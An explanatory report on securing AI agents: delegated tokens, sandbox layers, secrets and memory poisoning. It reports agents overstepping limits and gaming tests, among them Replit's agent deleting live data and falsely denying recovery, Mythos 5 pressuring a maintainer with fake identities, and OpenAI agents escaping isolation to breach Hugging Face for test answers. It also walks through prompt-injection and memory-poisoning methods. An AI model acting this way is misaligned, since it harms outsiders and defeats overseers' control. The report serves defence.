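Context.ai, the company that received the token, described the first part of the breach in its *Security Update* (2026). In June 2025, it released an office suite whose AI agents could act in users' other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant them in Vercel's Google Workspace, which provides its email and documents. In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems, called in investigators and shut down the affected systems. It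 learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably copied some users' OAuth tokens and used one to enter Vercel's Workspace.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and then moved into internal systems. There the attacker decrypted some customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys. Vercel let customers mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody could read it afterwards, but the attacker obtained variables that customers had not marked. Vercel told the affected customers to replace their credentials immediately. It later found a few more compromised accounts and closed the incident in October.

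Neither company reports that an agent misbehaved or that prompt injection was involved. Any app with the same token could have exposed Vercel this way. But agents make such grants more common, because an assistant that works across someone's applications needs access to many of them, and "Allow All" is the quickest way to provide it.

Context.ai emphasises the employee's choice and Vercel's settings, while Vercel traces the incident to the break-in at Context.ai. These accounts are compatible, and either company could have reduced the damage. Vercel could have restricted which outside apps its employees could authorise, and Context.ai could have requested access only to the documents that its agents were editing. Revoking the tokens quickly might also have helped, because tokens copied from a server still work after the server is closed, until they expire or the service that issued them revokes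 them.

### Giving agents their own identities

The OpenID Foundation's most important recommendation is that agents should have their own identities instead of borrowing a person's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have unique cryptographic keys or certificates and an entry in a registry. Services should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry. This would let a company cut off one agent without locking out an employee, and tell from its logs which actions were the agent's.

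But a separate identity does not limit an agent's access. The purchasing agent acted under its own identity, which helped the attacker because its actions looked normal in the logs. Identity specialists therefore also recommend recording delegation with a token that names both the agent and the person it is acting for. A service can then allow only the actions that both are permitted to take. This check would have stopped the update agent from deleting the firewall logs, because the employee who asked had no right to delete them. It solves the confused-deputy problem when someone with less access than the agent makes the request openly.

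Delegation records are much less useful against prompt injection. When the exchange-rate tool plants a request, the agent's token still names the employee who started the purchase, and that employee may well have the right to approve payments. The attacker doesn't appear in the record. Preventing this attack requires narrow credentials or rules that track where data came from.

Delegation is also harder when an agent works for a group. The OpenID Foundation describes an agent in a Slack channel with twelve members, each with different permissions. If the agent may do only what every member may do, adding one junior employee could make it nearly useless. If it may do anything that at least one member may do, a junior employee can use it to read a director's files. Current standards provide no way to specify either rule.

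Another proposal is to issue credentials for one task at a time, so that an agent has no access between tasks. The Foundation calls this zero standing privilege. When a task begins, a gateway issues a token that works for a fixed period, at one service, and only for the minimum operation required. The Foundation recommends that most tokens expire within minutes, but its members have seen companies store four-month tokens for their agents. A thief could use one of these for months. Short-lived tokens still need narrow scopes, because automated attackers can do a lot in five minutes and an attacker who controls the agent can keep requesting new tokens.

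A company may need to cancel an agent's access before its token expires, such as when the agent starts deleting files or the employee responsible for it leaves. The Foundation wants companies to be able to revoke an agent's identity immediately without affecting the employee's account or other agents. This is hard because a service may check only a token's signature and expiry date, neither of which changes when the owner cancels it. To detect the cancellation, the service has to check with the issuer or against a list of revoked tokens. The owner also has to cancel any refresh tokens, which an agent can use to get new access after its task has ended.

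### What existing standards supply

Companies can already do much of this with standards developed for other software. Booth and colleagues consider several for NIST's project on agent identity, including the three below.

| Standard | What it supplies | What agents still need |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Tokens with limited permissions and lifetimes; MCP uses it as its main method of authorisation | Finer permissions, protection for copied tokens, and delegation through several agents |
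| SPIFFE | A cryptographic identity for each running program, without a static secret | Rules for what the program may do, and a way to distinguish agents that differ only in their prompts |
| SCIM | A way to create, update and remove identities across many systems | Separate methods for logging in and granting access |

Extensions to OAuth address some of these needs. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The thief may be able to copy the key too, so the Foundation recommends storing credentials in protected hardware. Rich Authorization Requests can replace a general permission to make payments with permission to pay one supplier up to $4,000. This narrower permission would have limited the damage from the attack on the purchasing agent. DPoP wouldn't have stopped that attack, because the agent was using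 its own token.

Methods for handling delegation through a chain of agents are less developed. If a person's request passes through several agents, the final service may have a record of only the last agent and not the person. Transaction tokens are meant to carry the original authorisation through the chain, but the Foundation reported in March 2026 that few systems had implemented them. SPIFFE can't solve this problem because it identifies a program, not the person behind the request. Its identities also don't reflect an agent's instructions, so two agents running the same code may look alike even if one is instructed to summarise invoices and the other to pay them.

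NIST has mostly issued guidance so far. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines for protecting identity and access tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes recommendations for issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. These recommendations apply to ordinary cloud systems as well as agents. NIST's broader digital identity guidelines are also relevant, but *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) reports a consensus among commenters that they are incomplete for agents.

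The agent project is at an early stage. The February concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* from Identiverse. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since published a summary of the comments, and its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives the status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre plans to eventually publish a practice guide with examples built in its laboratories from commercial products.

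The project will initially cover only agents inside organisations, where the owner can control both the agent and the systems it uses. That excludes agents that shop on other companies' websites. If such an agent logs in with its user's password, the shop may be unable to tell it from a human customer. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is looking for ways to give these agents their own credentials tied to the user's identity, but this work is also at an early stage.

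### What companies report doing

Surveys suggest that many companies haven't taken basic steps to control what their agents can access. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that only 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review. The figure comes from a study by Syskit, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365 and so benefits if companies worry about permissions, but whether a company has completed a review is a fairly concrete question. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which a quarter of companies ran agents on APIs and four in ten hadn't worked out how those agents would log in.

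In a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates, 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). AsiaAI.FYI's *AI Agent Risks* (2026) adds that 94% were confident their agents stayed within scope, but only 32.7% had limited agents to the access their tasks required (least privilege). If these percentages cover the same respondents, at least 59% were confident despite having seen an agent exceed its scope.

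An agent that exceeded its scope could have opened one unnecessary file or deleted a database. Only 29.2% of EMA's respondents reported a measurable impact, so most companies that had seen an agent overstep may have suffered little harm. Many would have trouble finding out, though, since 46% couldn't fully trace what their agents had done over the previous 30 days. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes another survey, in which 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off but only 49% could audit every action. Poor records also make it harder to reduce an agent's access, because a company that can't see which permissions an agent uses can't safely remove the others.

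## Agents that run code and reach the open internet

A command line is the broadest tool an agent can have, because it lets the agent run any program installed on the computer. The agent can also open every file its account has access to, use any credentials in those files, and connect to every network the machine can reach. Because it can write new programs too, nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

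Coding agents need to run programs in order to test them. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, attributes much of the danger to "ambient authority", the credentials, network access and system rights that a program gets automatically from the environment it runs in. A program started from a command line normally inherits that session's environment variables, so a key meant for one program is available to every other program started there.

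An agent with open internet access can leak data, and if it also has a command line, it can attack other people's computers as well as damage its owner's systems.

### How a line of text becomes a running program

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to find popular software projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to one project's installation instructions (the README file) telling AI agents to download and run a program.

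1. The agent downloads the project and reads the README, which enters the context window.
2. The model writes its next tool request. Installing a project usually means running the commands in its README, so the attacker's line looks like another installation step.
3. The harness passes the command to the shell, the program that interprets commands. The shell checks what the agent's account may do, but it has no information about who suggested the command.
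4. The attacker's program starts. It inherits the environment variables and the network connection, so it can send any keys it finds to the attacker.

None of this requires a software bug. A filter for malicious instructions is of limited use here because a README is supposed to contain instructions. Dehghantanha therefore treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output other software must check before running it.

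Goel tested a simple agent built on GPT-5.1 in four scenarios, running each ten times without defenses. In one, the task required only reading and writing files, but the agent used the command line anyway in four runs. In another, it followed instructions planted in project files in nine runs. In the last two, untrusted commands or scripts could reach secrets in the agent's environment, and all 20 runs were unsafe. Ten runs per scenario is very few, and Goel designed the scenarios to bring out these failures, so the rates don't predict how a commercial product would behave. The four runs in the first scenario are still informative because nobody was attacking the agent. The owner could have prevented them by leaving the command line out of the tools for that task.

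Bugs in the surrounding software add to the danger. Dehghantanha cites an early study that used a tool called LLMSmith to find 19 flaws across 11 agent frameworks. Each flaw allowed remote code execution, which means an outsider could run code of their choosing on someone else's computer. Developers have since fixed many such flaws, but researchers keep finding new ones in coding assistants.

Several of the newer flaws involved settings files. In August 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that planted text could get GitHub Copilot to edit a settings file in the user's project and turn off its own requests for approval. Aim Security reported a similar flaw in the code editor Cursor, whose agent could edit the file that lists which programs the editor starts. In February 2026, the security company Check Point described flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run commands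 or send out the developer's API key before the developer had agreed to trust the project. The vendors fixed all of these flaws. In each case, a file that the agent or a stranger could write also determined what the agent was allowed to do, so it is safer to keep an agent's settings outside the folders it can change.

### The Replit deletion

The best-known case of an agent causing harm without an attacker happened in July 2025, when Replit's agent ran a command that deleted a live application's data, including records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had spent more than a week building the application with the agent and had told it to make no further changes without permission. After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback feature and it worked.

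Nothing in the database enforced Lemkin's instruction, and the agent had access to the live application's database while doing development work. In response, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, introduced automatic separation of development and production databases. The agent's false statement about the rollback could have done further damage if Lemkin had believed it, so an owner should check the backups directly after such an accident.

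### Tests that reached real people and companies

In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that agents had acted against real systems during tests of their hacking ability. All three had switched off safeguards that released products have, in order to measure what the models could do. The agents reached the internet in different ways.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.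 The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits, though agents overstepped those limits in some runs without this fault. AISI had no live monitoring designed for the exercise. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but the open internet connection left systems outside AISI exposed.

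Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, six of which led to unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the machines connected. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, gaining access to several hundred rows of live data. By September, Anthropic had counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside company. A larger scan, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, found no others as severe.

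Anthropic's total includes every run it reviewed in which Claude could have obtained internet access, while AISI's covers one comparison of two exercises with the connection open throughout. The counts therefore don't show that Anthropic's models were safer in its own tests than in AISI's.

The models' judgements about whether they were acting on real systems were a poor safeguard. Opus 4.7 continued after identifying its target as real. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the system's date was in 2026. It published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped when it identified its target as real, but it had already broken in.

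*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's test and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Telling a model that its environment is simulated therefore can't replace closing its network connection. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

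Some later cases arose under more ordinary conditions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee requirement for data, and exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

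### The Hugging Face breach in both companies' accounts

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but they found a way online and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an autonomous agent system entered part of the company's production infrastructure over a weekend and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and did not yet know whose agents were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and had been running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model during an internal test. The two companies' statements agree on the main facts.

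OpenAI later reported more damage than was previously known. According to its technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's statement doesn't mention the repositories, but the company published it while still assessing the damage.

The first statement also gives a more favourable picture of OpenAI's controls than the technical report does. It says that OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally. But the team's own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and the team connected the two events the next day. The statement also calls the test environment "highly isolated", though the technical report shows that agents had obtained unintended internet access from the research environment by late May. In June, responders traced suspicious activity to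 the hacking test, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it.

The agents were trying to obtain answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in messages they left for one another. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, which made them more likely to look for a way out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall by a factor of more than 100 when they run with the ChatGPT harness and system prompt. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often a customer's agent would do this, but strong evidence that a capable agent can get through isolation that its owner considered adequate.

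### Isolation, layer by layer

An agent's sandbox usually contains only the commands and programs the model asks to run, while the model runs elsewhere. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* uses this arrangement for safety tests, and many coding agents use it too. A sandbox may combine several layers.

| Layer | What it limits | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| File limits | Which folders a program can read or change | Damage inside the permitted folders, or sending their contents out |
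| Process limits | Which system functions a program can use, and how much memory and computing time | Harmful use of the functions that remain |
| Container | Which files, processes and network connections a program can see | Attacks on the operating-system kernel it shares with the host |
| Virtual machine | Access to the host, by giving programs their own operating system | Misuse of permitted connections, and rare flaws in the software that runs the machine |
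| Network allow list | Which outside addresses a program can contact | Misuse of an approved service |

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and every program has to go through it to use memory, files and devices. Containers on the same computer share one kernel, which gives each container a separate view of the system. If an agent's code exploits a flaw in that kernel, it may gain control of the computer and every other container on it. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines from the computer they run on. A hypervisor usually offers programs fewer functions to attack than a full kernel does, which is the main reason some practitioners prefer virtual machines for untrusted code.

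Tests support some of this concern. AISI built SandboxEscapeBench to measure whether agents can break out of containers. Each container runs inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escapes is still isolated from real infrastructure. DIGIT reports that leading models could reliably exploit unpatched software and configuration mistakes such as excessive privileges. None solved the hardest scenarios, which would take an experienced professional one to two hours, but the models did better with more compute. In July, OpenAI's research model went from its sandbox to full control of the virtual machine that hosted it, so nobody should assume containers will hold against the most capable models.

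But a virtual machine alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. After the agent took control of the host machine, OpenAI's network rules blocked its attempt to reach the internet. The agent then got out through an internal service that OpenAI had provided for installing software packages. The service had internet access, and the agent exploited a previously unknown flaw to make it forward other requests. Network limits therefore also depend on the security of the services an agent can still reach.

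One safer arrangement is to copy approved packages in advance to a server with no outside connection. Staff then have to add new packages and keep the old ones up to date, which slows work that needs unusual software. The copies also don't help if someone tampered with a package before it was copied.

Allow lists have similar gaps. Approving a whole site can be too broad, as in the GitHub exploit. A rule that let Mythos 5 download from GitHub but not create accounts or post there would have blocked much of its attack on the open-source project. Anthropic also found that Claude used URL shorteners to get around limits in its fetch tool, so an allow list has to restrict a request's final destination as well as its first address.

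An agent can learn more than the owner expects, even on a closed network. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox whose only outside connections were internal proxies to language models. The agent still identified the organisation and the operator's full name, worked out part of the cloud set-up and reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research. It found some of this information in names in the network configuration and security certificates. Although this was not a breakout, the information would help an attacker plan one.

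Set-up mistakes may matter as much as the choice of layers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of recent tests found no case in which a model broke through its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. The review did find that models had used various misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Owners can catch such mistakes by running, inside the sandbox, a harmless program that tries to open forbidden files and contact forbidden addresses. They can repeat the test whenever the set-up changes.

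Virtual machines can run with little computing overhead. Amazon's Firecracker, a minimal virtual machine designed for cloud services, can start in about an eighth of a second and adds less than five megabytes of memory, which is negligible for an agent that works for several minutes. Giving the agent the files, software and connections it needs is usually the larger burden. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code, with separate network limits on the sandbox and on the computers that host it. It reports that its response to the incident caused significant expense and delays to research.

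Sandboxing can also save time. Anthropic reported in 2025 that limiting Claude Code's access to files and the network had reduced its requests for permission by 84% in internal use, because the agent could run more commands without asking. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented.

### Keeping secrets and live systems out of reach

The best protection for a password or key is to keep it out of the sandbox. A small program outside the sandbox can hold the key instead. The agent sends its request without a key, and the program checks the request, adds the key and forwards it to the service. If an attacker hijacks the agent with planted text, they can't copy the key, but they may still be able to misuse the service through the outside program, so the key also needs narrow permissions.

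Secrets can return to the sandbox in less obvious ways. In Goel's example, a tool fails and writes an API key to an error log, which the agent then reads. Filters can remove text that looks like a key, but they miss some keys and delete harmless text. Stopping tools from logging keys is more reliable.

Test and production systems need separate accounts, credentials and networks. A separate database is little help if the agent also has the password to the live one. The separation also has to cover software that acts on the agent's behalf. In another of Goel's examples, an agent runs in a sandbox but can start an automated pipeline that tests and releases software. The pipeline has production credentials, so a script written by the agent may run with access that the agent lacks. An owner can avoid this by letting the agent start only a test pipeline without those credentials, and releasing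 the software through a second pipeline that the agent can't start or edit.

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the testers' fictional company had the same name as an active website. The testers could have avoided this by using a domain ending that internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it, such as ".test". That would not have been enough on its own, because a model that can't reach its fictional target may turn to real ones. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a model did this and scanned about 9,000 real targets.

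Separation makes some work harder. A bug may appear only with real data, but copying customers' records into a test system exposes them to the agent. Invented or masked data avoids this exposure but may not reproduce the bug. A read-only copy with the sensitive fields removed is often a reasonable compromise, if someone checks the remaining data for anything sensitive.

Backups limit the damage if an agent still gets into a live system, but only if the agent can't change or delete them. They should therefore be in a separate account whose credentials are never in the sandbox. Many storage services can also block all deletion for a fixed period, even by an administrator. The owner pays for the extra storage and can't delete an unwanted copy early.

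The timing of backups determines how much data a company can lose. If it backs up its database at midnight and an agent deletes the database at five in the afternoon, the company loses 17 hours of changes. Hourly backups would reduce the loss to an hour at most. If the agent corrupts records without anyone noticing for two weeks, the company needs a copy more than two weeks old, and it has to work out which later changes to keep. Staff should also practise restoring the data, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

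## Memory that carries over between sessions

An agent's memory can also hold false records for weeks before anyone notices. A prompt injection normally stops affecting the agent when the session ends. But if the agent saves some of the injected text to memory, the attacker can influence later sessions without sending anything more, even after the original email or web page is gone.

### Four kinds of memory

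Agents keep information in several places, which differ in who can write to them and when the model reads them.

| Kind of memory | Who can write to it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Running context | The developer, the user, the model and anyone whose text a tool returns | On every call, until the session ends or the harness shortens the text |
| Saved summaries and preferences | The user, and the model or a separate memory program | In later sessions, either every time or when an entry seems relevant |
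| Document stores searched at run time (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) | Anyone who can add or edit a document, sometimes including customers or the public | When a search matches a passage to the request |
| Instruction files | The user, colleagues, and any program running under the user's account | At startup, before the user's first request |

An attacker usually can't write to an agent's saved memories directly, but can plant text where the agent will read it. The agent then saves that text using its own access, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

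Some products search saved memories and documents by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The software returns the entries whose numbers are closest to those of the user's request. As *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out, this search ranks entries by similarity without checking whether they are trustworthy. A false statement worded like the user's question can therefore rank above a true one.

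### Writing, retrieval and effect

Memory poisoning works only if all three of its stages succeed. Suppose an agent reads a web page and saves a note that the user wants all exported files uploaded to an attacker's site (write). Three weeks later, the user asks for an export of the customer list, and the software puts the note in the context window (retrieval). The agent then uploads the list to that site (effect).

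The delay makes the attack hard to detect. The agent reads the malicious page in one session and takes the harmful action in a later one, so a monitor that examines one session at a time may find nothing wrong with either.

It is also hard to find out who planted the text in the agent's memory. The agent may have rewritten it in its own words, so the note looks like any other. If the note doesn't record its source, an investigator has to search the logs of old sessions, which the company may have deleted.

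An agent that acts on a false note may save a record of what it did, which creates a second poisoned entry. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) observed this in all five memory systems they tested. Deleting the first note may therefore leave others that have the same effect.

### The Gemini and MemoryTrap cases

In *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Johann Rehberger showed that a document could plant false memories in Google's Gemini assistant. Gemini generally avoided using sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while it processed untrusted text. Rehberger got around this by delaying the request to save memories. The document led Gemini to include a conditional instruction in its summary, and the user's next ordinary reply met the condition. Gemini treated the request as the user's own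 and saved several false facts, including that the user was 102 years old. It later repeated that age when asked.

The attacker only had to get the user to open a document and continue the conversation. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, and Gemini displayed a notice whenever it saved a memory. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual could still be significant. The demonstration doesn't show that the false memory could cause a harmful action. Sotiropoulos describes the attack as influencing Gemini's behaviour weeks later, but Rehberger's post doesn't report a test that long.

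The second case, MemoryTrap, involved much more access. Cisco researchers prepared a code repository whose installation script overwrote Claude Code's memory files for every project on the computer. The script ran only after the user asked the agent to set up the repository, accepted a trust prompt and approved the installation. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt, where they had the same authority as its core instructions. The script also changed a global setting to add more text to the context window before every prompt.

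When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to store an API key, it recommended putting the key directly in the project's source code and gave no security warning. The attacker's script was already running with the user's access, so it could have stolen keys without touching the agent's memory. The poisoned memory gave the attacker lasting influence over the agent's advice, which a user might be slower to notice than a theft.

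Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. This gave the memories less authority, but a program running as the user could still edit them. Anthropic told Cisco that it treats such programs as fully trusted and that users are responsible for checking the software they install. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with one of the discoverers, says the poison spreads between users and sub-agents. Cisco's report demonstrates spread only across one user's projects and sessions, and mentions spread to colleagues as a possible next step.

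### What the early experiments assumed

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who can insert records directly into an agent's memory or document store and inspect the embedding model. The attack works only when the user's request contains a trigger phrase. An optimisation program chooses a phrase that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of the embedding space. The poisoned records contain the same phrase, so the search returns them for those requests and almost never for others.

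The search retrieved poisoned records 82% of the time, and 63% of attacks succeeded from start to finish, although fewer than one record in 1,000 was poisoned. These results are most relevant to agents that use a public or third-party document store, because few outsiders can insert records into a private one. The attacker also has to get the trigger into someone's request.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, MINJA, that removes most of these requirements. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory all users share. For example, the attacker asks a medical agent about patient A and adds a false claim that A's records are now filed under patient B. The agent saves the question and its own mistaken reasoning as an example for later use. The attacker repeats this with shorter and shorter versions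 of the claim, until the saved questions look normal. When a doctor asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these examples and looks up patient B.

Across three kinds of agent, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the intended false reasoning, as did 76.8% of later test queries about the victim. This attack works only if users share memory or the attacker can take over the victim's account. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier studies for assuming direct access to the memory store or the agent.

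The early tests also used nearly empty memories, so poisoned records had few genuine ones to compete with. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, MINJA's success on one set of patient records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. On a second medical dataset and a shopping task, it stayed above 80%. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory that started with six genuine records, two of them about the victim. Success fell from 62% to 7% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 53% to zero for a small Llama model. But the study used only one pair of patients, and its attacker made two poisoning queries before each test, compared with 15 starting queries in most of Dong and colleagues' experiments. Genuine records help, but a persistent attacker may add enough poisoned ones to outnumber them.

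### Attacks through a document or tool result

More recent studies assume an attacker who controls only something the agent reads, which is realistic for most office and web agents. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 700 pairings of a document with a false memory. The attacker couldn't see the memory store or take part in later conversations.

When the models managed their own memories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved false preferences and beliefs in 64% of cases, and GPT-5.5 saved them in up to 99.8%. Memories intended to change an agent's actions were harder to plant in some models. Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5% of them, while GPT-5.4 saved 97%.

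A separate memory program retrieved the false entry for 90% to 98% of later requests on a related subject, but for only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once a false entry was in the context window during a related agent task, it affected the agent's behaviour in 60% to 89% of cases. With all three stages combined, attacks meant to change an agent's actions succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model. An attacker is therefore most likely to succeed with a false memory about something the user often asks for.

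Yang and colleagues poisoned a single tool result and tracked its effect on an agent through a series of later tasks. The agent used GPT-5.6 Luna with each of five memory systems. When the tasks came from one area of work, such as banking, plain planted text achieved the attacker's goal at least once after the first session in 15% to 46% of series. Text that a program had tuned for each memory system did so in 30% to 71%.

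Whether planted text was saved and later retrieved depended heavily on the design of the memory system. Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from each session, saved the plain planted text in only 61% of series, while the other systems saved it in nearly all. Graphiti saved it but usually didn't retrieve it, because its search returns short facts about relationships instead of the full record.

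The researchers also filled the memories with about 50 earlier conversations before starting a mixed series of tasks. The attack then failed completely against a system called Letta, but still worked against the other four. Memora was the most vulnerable. The attack affected only 5% of its later tasks, but 45% of the series had at least one affected task.

### Checking entries before saving them

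A filter can check each proposed memory and reject any that looks like an attack. This works best when the entry contains an obvious instruction. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that such defences are much less effective against more complex attacks, including entries that do harm only when combined with others or triggered later.

A filter may miss a plain false statement because the text contains nothing suspicious. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted ordinary sentences with wrong facts, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. They made up 1.2% of the memory and cut the accuracy of the agent's answers from 85% to 30%. The filter in Karunanidhi's own open-source memory software, which caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, rejected none of the 360 false entries. To catch the wrong number of playlists, it would have needed the correct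 number for comparison. The attacker knew what questions the agent would face, but needed no special wording or repeated attempts.

Models show a similar weakness when they choose what to save. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) gave six current models planted documents in a simulated office. Five saved something from 12% of the bluntly worded documents but from 53% of the plainly worded ones. Caution also led GPT-6 Luna to save none of the eight genuine supplier accounts that arrived in outside documents.

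### Using an entry's origin to limit its authority

A system can record where each memory entry came from and limit what the agent may do with it, instead of judging whether the entry is true. This record has to be kept when the agent rewrites the text, because a summary of a malicious web page may otherwise look like the agent's own note. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this problem laundering. The remedy is to keep treating every note based on untrusted text as untrusted. *MemLineage* (2026) also adds a cryptographic signature to each entry and records which entries came from which others.

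Motwani's rules show how this can stop a payment. Suppose the office manager has never given the agent a florist's bank details.

1. An email arrives with a false account number for the florist, and the model proposes saving it. The harness labels the entry "untrusted", records which email it came from and sets it to expire after 20 sessions. The model can't change the label.
2. A few sessions later, the harness tidies the memory. It never merges trusted and untrusted entries, so the false account number can't pick up the authority of something the manager said.
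3. The manager asks the agent to pay the florist. The search returns the false number, and the model proposes a payment to that account.
4. Ordinary code sees that the number comes from an untrusted entry and that a payment is a consequential action. It holds the payment and shows the manager the number and its source.
5. The manager phones the florist, learns that the number is false and refuses. If the number had been genuine, the manager's approval would have turned it into a trusted entry for later payments.

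The same rules would let the agent put the number in a draft payment sheet, because a draft has no outside effect. The draft could still mislead the manager into making the payment by hand.

Motwani compared these rules with an undefended agent and with one that showed the model the labels but didn't enforce them. Each model faced 150 planted items over five runs of 60 sessions. The table shows the share of items that later caused a wrong action.

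| Model | No defence | Labels only | Labels and enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone were nearly enough for four models, but an owner can't count on a model to follow them, and an update could change the model's behaviour. The remaining 5% for Llama came from a simulated user who approved one in ten bad requests. When that user approved half of the bad requests, the figure rose to 15%.

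With the defense on and no attacker present, every model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with 89% to 100% without the defense. Most of the drop came from genuine outside facts, which the user had to confirm or supply the first time an action depended on them. The user's extra work therefore grows with the number of new facts, not the number of requests. The drawbacks may be greater with real users, since Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer.

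Merging memory entries can undo these benefits. In the version with labels only, the harness merged the user's answers with untrusted entries on the same subject, which made the result untrusted. Gemini then asked again for details the user had already given, in 80 of its 155 exchanges with the user.

An entry's origin is less useful for ranking search results than for restricting actions. Karunanidhi's software lowered the scores of untrusted entries, but the penalty could offset a lead of only 0.175 in similarity to the question. The false statements led by 0.32, so they still ranked above the correct ones. A larger penalty restored much of the lost accuracy, but when the correct answers also came from untrusted sources, the search found none of them and accuracy fell to 4%. A rule on actions avoids this problem because the agent can still read an untrusted fact, even if it can't act on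 that fact alone.

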